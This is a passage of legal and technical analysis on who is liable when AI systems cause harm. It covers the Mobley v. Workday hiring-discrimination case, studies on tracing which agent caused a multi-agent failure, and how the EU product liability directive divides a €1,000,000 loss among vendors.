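A claimant may be able to hold an AI vendor liable without showing that it forms one enterprise with its customers. The leading American example is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. He sued Workday in 2023 after being rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its recruitment software. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes that Mobley does not claim Workday was the employer.

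Federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that employers had delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which would make it their agent (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). She distinguished software that takes part in the decision from software that mechanically applies an employer's own criteria.

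Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that Judge Lin wanted to avoid loopholes in liability and that the EEOC supported the agency theory. Lin imagined a vendor that deliberately builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges without telling its customers. The employers using the tool would not have intended to discriminate, so if the law covered only employers, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

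Agency is narrower than enterprise liability because it depends on the function the employer delegated. On the recruitment platform, the vendor of the résumé screener could be the employer's agent, and perhaps the maker of the video module could too. The sentiment dashboard's maker would not be, because the dashboard has no role in choosing candidates. The lab that developed the assistant's language model is unlikely to be an agent, since the employer delegated no hiring decision to it. A vendor that is an agent answers only for its own part in the hiring decision.

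### Whether HiredScore belonged in the same case

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action, in which people with similar claims can join one lawsuit. It covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and did not receive a recommendation. Law and the Workplace reports that the group may include millions of people.

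The parties then disagreed about HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024, after the lawsuit began. Workday argued that HiredScore's AI features were a separate product built on different technology. On 29 July 2025 the judge included applicants whom those features had processed, and Workday had until 20 August to identify the customers that used them, according to AI Standard of Care. AI CERTs reports that the disputed tools include Workday's Candidate Skills Match and HiredScore's Spotlight.

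Including HiredScore was reasonable when deciding whom to notify. Applicants could hardly know which program had scored them, and excluding HiredScore's features could have left people with similar complaints unaware of the case. But buying HiredScore did not make its software work like Workday's. If Workday's Candidate Skills Match favours younger applicants, that would be only weak evidence that HiredScore's Spotlight does too. The court can keep both groups of applicants in one lawsuit for now and still require separate statistical evidence for each tool. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* indicates that Workday will have another chance to oppose the collective action after the parties have exchanged evidence.

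Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs. HR Dive reports that Workday challenged the age claims in January, arguing that the federal law on age discrimination does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, meaning unintentional but disproportionate harm to a group. Two federal appeals courts had agreed, but their rulings do not bind the court in California.

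In June 2026, Lin ruled on another attempt by Workday to have claims dismissed. She rejected a claim about Asian American applicants but let allegations about Black applicants, women and people over 40 continue, according to CCStartup. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* explains that Workday must also face claims under California law because its headquarters there gave them a sufficient basis. By early December 2026, apparently no court had decided whether the tools discriminated or whether Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

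## Tracing the part that failed and dividing the damages

The case for holding several companies jointly liable is strongest when nobody can tell whose part failed. If an expert could read the logs of the hospital's four systems and reliably identify the faulty one, the patient could sue its vendor, and there would be little reason to hold the others liable. Since 2025, researchers have measured how well such tracing works, mostly on teams of AI agents that failed a task.

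### How often the failing agent can be found

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected logs of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems had tried to answer practical questions, for example by searching the web. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

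The researchers then had language models, mainly GPT-4o, look for the same agent and step in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names both.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then halves that part again until one step is left.

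Reading the whole log at once was the best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure, with 53.5% accuracy. Random guessing would have named the right agent in 12% to 29% of runs, depending on the type of system. The best method for identifying the decisive step was reading the log step by step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy on the step was close to zero.

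The experts needed about 84 hours in total, or less than half an hour per failure. That is slow for a developer with thousands of failures to examine, but it is little time for a court deciding a million-euro claim. The bigger problem for a court is that the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations.

Newer methods do much better on the same failures. The method in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) apparently has the highest result so far, identifying the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%. It maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps to their consequences. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, but a second agent overlooked a film in it, so the final answer was five films instead of six. The method attributed the error to the second agent, as the experts had. When the same model simply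 read the whole log, it found the exact step in only 17.9% of runs, so the improvement did not come from a newer model alone.

Finding the step that caused a failure is still difficult in long logs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) compared nine methods on 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, and the best method found the exact step in 23.6% of runs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 33.3% of 220 other failures, even with complete logs and the ability to rerun the systems.

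| Test | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| 184 failures, Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| The same 184 failures, Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| 220 failures with full logs and reruns, Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 1,140 long runs, Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Some published scores for finding the step that caused a failure are far higher because researchers planted the errors. The method in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 91.4% of planted errors but only 27% to 45% of the decisive steps in natural failures. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap, 90.9% against 27.1% on one set of natural failures. Its method still found 86.8% of the planted errors with the content words hidden, which suggests that planting an error leaves traces unrelated to its meaning. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) identifies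 one such trace. In one part of the data, a mismatch between two records revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs. After removing this clue, the researchers still found 80.9% of the planted steps in that part, so the clue doesn't explain the whole gap. A vendor that advertises 90% accuracy should therefore have to say whether the errors in its test were natural.

A court usually needs to know which agent failed more than which step failed, because the agent can be traced to a vendor. At 72% accuracy, more than a quarter of lawsuits would start with the wrong agent. That accuracy is good enough to tell an expert where to look first, but not to decide who pays. None of these tests involved a chain like the hospital's, but the hospital may be an easier case because its four systems exchange only a few numbers. If the hospital keeps good records, the argument for treating all parts as one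 system is therefore weaker there than for a long run by many agents.

### The part that erred and the company that should have prevented it

Even a perfect trace would not settle who is responsible, because researchers define the decisive step differently. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 5, and a second agent, whose job is to catch invented facts, approves it at step 7. Zhang and colleagues would choose step 5 if correcting it would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would choose step 7, because the system could still recover until the second agent approved the invented fact.

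In the hospital's missed alert, the updated risk score (System A) put the patient in the low-risk group, so the ward monitor (System C) used its looser threshold. If an expert reran the case with the old score, or with the new score and the tighter threshold, the monitor would alert staff. Either change would have helped the patient, so the reruns don't settle whether to attribute the failure to the score or the threshold.

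The most important failures may be things people didn't do, which a log of the systems' actions doesn't record. A's vendor could have warned customers about the changed scores, C's vendor could have built in a version check, and the hospital could have delayed the update. To find these failures, a court has to look at contracts, instructions and emails, and decide what each party should have done.

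Most of the tests also force the tracer to name a single culprit, while a court can divide responsibility. *POIROT* (2026) comes closer to the legal problem. It describes a clinical team of seven components, including agents, hardware and humans, in which any combination can be at fault. That gives

2^7 = 128

possible answers. In one planted error, a parent presses the team to exceed the number of therapy sessions that the protocol allows. For lawsuits, Mukherjee and Chang propose using their graph to apportion culpability among developers, companies that fine-tune models, deployers and users.

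An accuracy score should not be turned into a share of the damages. If a tool assigns a 70% probability that the monitor failed, that is no reason to make the monitor's vendor bear 70% of the loss, because the monitor might be entirely at fault or not at all.

### What a useful log contains

Chen and colleagues found that good logs make tracing easier. With full logs, their main method found the right agent in 66% of failures and the exact step in 30%. These figures fell to 56% and 19% when they removed the inputs each agent had received, and to 54% and 17% when they also removed the description of the system. They also estimate that, with logs that contain only outputs, developers could not reliably trace at least 21% of the failures that Zhang and colleagues collected.

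*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) asks whether the visible record distinguishes the origin of a fault from its activation, the first visible deviation, the later symptoms and the final result. In the hospital, these could be A's update, the arrival of the new score at C, the choice of the looser threshold, the missing alert and the patient's injury. A log that recorded only alerts would show none of the first three. C's log should therefore include the score it received, the version of A that produced it, the threshold it chose and the patient's heart rate.

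Nannini and colleagues list two draft standards that would add detail to the EU AI Act's logging duty, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and one on AI system logging alone. But the duty applies to each high-risk system, so four systems could each have a log without the logs showing which of A's scores C was using at a given moment. The hospital should require its vendors to use common patient identifiers and synchronised clocks. It should not rely on the Act for now, because the high-risk duties for medical devices start only in August 2028.

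### How the product liability directive helps with missing proof

Under the European Union's new product liability directive, once the patient has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the vendors to disclose their relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the vendors to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when it is a million lines of machine data. Vendors can request evidence from the patient too.

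The patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court must presume that a product was defective in any of these cases:

- The vendor fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that exists to protect against the risk in question.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

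If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that what remains unproven is at least likely. As Mondaq's *Defective by Design* puts it, someone injured by an AI system should not have to explain precisely how the system works. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

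A vendor that keeps no logs could argue that it has none to disclose, since the duty of disclosure covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Once the AI Act's logging duty applies, the patient could answer that the missing log breaches a mandatory safety requirement. The vendor would reply that a log records harm but does not prevent it. The patient seems to have the better argument where the log would have revealed the danger in time, but no court has decided this.

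Records of other failures may also help. According to Mondaq, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on defective pacemakers and implanted defibrillators in 2015. It allowed judges to treat a device as defective if its product group failed much more often than normal, without proof that the specific device was faulty. Automatic tracing could help here because it is better at patterns than at single cases. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, all three methods correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system caused the most failures overall. If monitors like C had missed alerts in thirty hospitals after similar updates, that pattern could support the patient's claim even if the patient's own log was incomplete.

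The patient must still prove the injury and its cost, make the claim plausible before seeing the vendors' records, and show that a defect or causal link is likely before the rule on excessive difficulty applies. They have to do this for a particular product, since the directive has no presumption that at least one of several products was defective. The patient has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company that may be liable. The claim normally expires ten years after the vendor placed the product on the market.

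### Dividing a loss of one million euros

Suppose the patient's injury costs €1,000,000. All the products are new enough for the directive, and a court finds that three of them were defective and contributed to the injury. It sets these shares:

- 50% for the vendor of the ward monitor (System C)
- 30% for the vendor of the risk score (System A)
- 20% for the vendor of the anaesthetic adviser (System B)

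If all three can pay, they finally bear €500,000, €300,000 and €200,000. But suppose B's vendor is insolvent and has no insurance.

Under several liability, each vendor owes the patient only its own share. The patient gets €800,000 and bears the missing €200,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can claim the whole €1,000,000 from either of the other vendors. If those two then spread the gap in proportion to their shares, C's vendor bears

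€500,000 + €200,000 × 50/80 = €625,000,

and A's vendor bears

€300,000 + €200,000 × 30/80 = €375,000.

| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of C | €500,000 | €625,000 |
| Vendor of A | €300,000 | €375,000 |
| Vendor of B, insolvent | €0 | €0 |
| Patient receives | €800,000 | €1,000,000 |

The European Union's directive requires joint and several liability here but leaves national law to decide how the companies divide the damages, so the proportional split is an assumption. If a national rule made whichever company had paid the patient cover the gap, and C's vendor had paid, C's vendor would bear €700,000 and A's vendor €300,000.

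Joint and several liability can be harsh on a solvent vendor. If the vendors of A and C were insolvent, B's vendor would have to pay the full €1,000,000, five times its share. Under several liability, the patient would receive only €200,000. It is fairer to put the loss on a company that sold a defective product than on a patient who did nothing wrong.

Even if the hospital carelessly installed A's update without testing it, the vendors must pay the patient in full, though they can try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. Only the patient's own fault, or the fault of someone the patient is responsible for, can reduce the claim.

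### The same loss without proof

Now suppose the logs are gone. An expert is certain that exactly one of the three products was defective and caused the injury, and puts the chances at 50% for C, 30% for A and 20% for B. The numbers are the same as before, but they are now probabilities rather than shares of responsibility.

If the court requires a probability above 50%, the patient loses against each vendor and receives nothing, although everyone agrees that one of the three products caused the injury. The directive's presumption for difficult cases might help against C's vendor, because it only requires the defect to be "likely" and gives no percentage. The court can hardly presume that all three products were defective, since it knows that only one was.

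The patient has a better chance if the monitor visibly failed. An alarm that stays silent while a patient deteriorates looks like an obvious malfunction, and the court must presume a defect when there is one. Brain damage from late treatment is typical of that defect, so the court must also presume that the defect caused it. C's vendor then owes the full €1,000,000 unless it can rebut these presumptions. It would have trouble recovering anything from the other two vendors, because nobody can show that they are liable. B's insolvency does not change the result.

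| What the court finds | Patient receives | Vendor of C finally bears |
|---|---|---|
| No product is likely enough to have been defective | €0 | €0 |
| C malfunctioned, and its vendor cannot rebut the presumptions | €1,000,000 | Probably €1,000,000 |

When proof is missing, the loss therefore tends to fall on the company whose product failed most visibly, or on the patient. That gives C's vendor a strong reason to log everything its monitor receives, but A's vendor has much less reason to keep records.

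If one company had sold the systems as a bundle, the patient could sue that company without knowing which part failed. Under the expert group's rule on commercial and technological units, which the EU did not adopt, the bundle's suppliers would be liable too. If three suppliers then split the loss equally because no evidence supported a different split, each would pay about €333,000. If one was insolvent, the other two would each pay €500,000.

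### How contracts and insurance change who pays

Under the directive, a vendor cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but vendors can agree on how to divide the cost among themselves. In the example with proven shares, suppose the patient collects the whole €1,000,000 from C's vendor. The figures below assume that national law divides the gap proportionally and enforces the contracts.

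| Arrangement | Vendor of C bears | Vendor of A bears | Insurers pay | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract or insurance | €625,000 | €375,000 | €0 | €1,000,000 |
| A contract caps what A's vendor must repay at €200,000 | €800,000 | €200,000 | €0 | €1,000,000 |
| The same cap, and C's vendor has insurance for up to €700,000 above the first €50,000 | €100,000 | €200,000 | €700,000 | €1,000,000 |
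| No cap, but B's vendor has insurance that covers its share | €500,000 | €300,000 | €200,000 | €1,000,000 |

If B's insurance still pays after B's vendor becomes insolvent, nobody else has to bear that vendor's share. A company that assembles a bundle should therefore check each supplier's insurance as carefully as its software. When the hospital connects the systems itself, the vendors may have no contracts with each other, so the hospital would have to require the insurance in its purchase terms.

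The European Union's directive has a special rule for small software companies. Suppose a defect in a three-person company's program, which is part of C, caused the injury. If C's vendor had agreed by contract not to seek repayment from the small company, the vendor has to keep to that agreement and bear the loss itself. The patient could still sue the small company. A three-person subsidiary of a large AI lab would normally not qualify for this rule, because linked companies count towards its size.

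None of this helps the victim if every liable vendor is insolvent and uninsured. The directive allows member states to compensate such victims through special schemes, preferably ones not funded with public money, but does not require them to. It doesn't require vendors to buy insurance either. The European Commission has until 9 December 2030 to report on whether such insurance is available.
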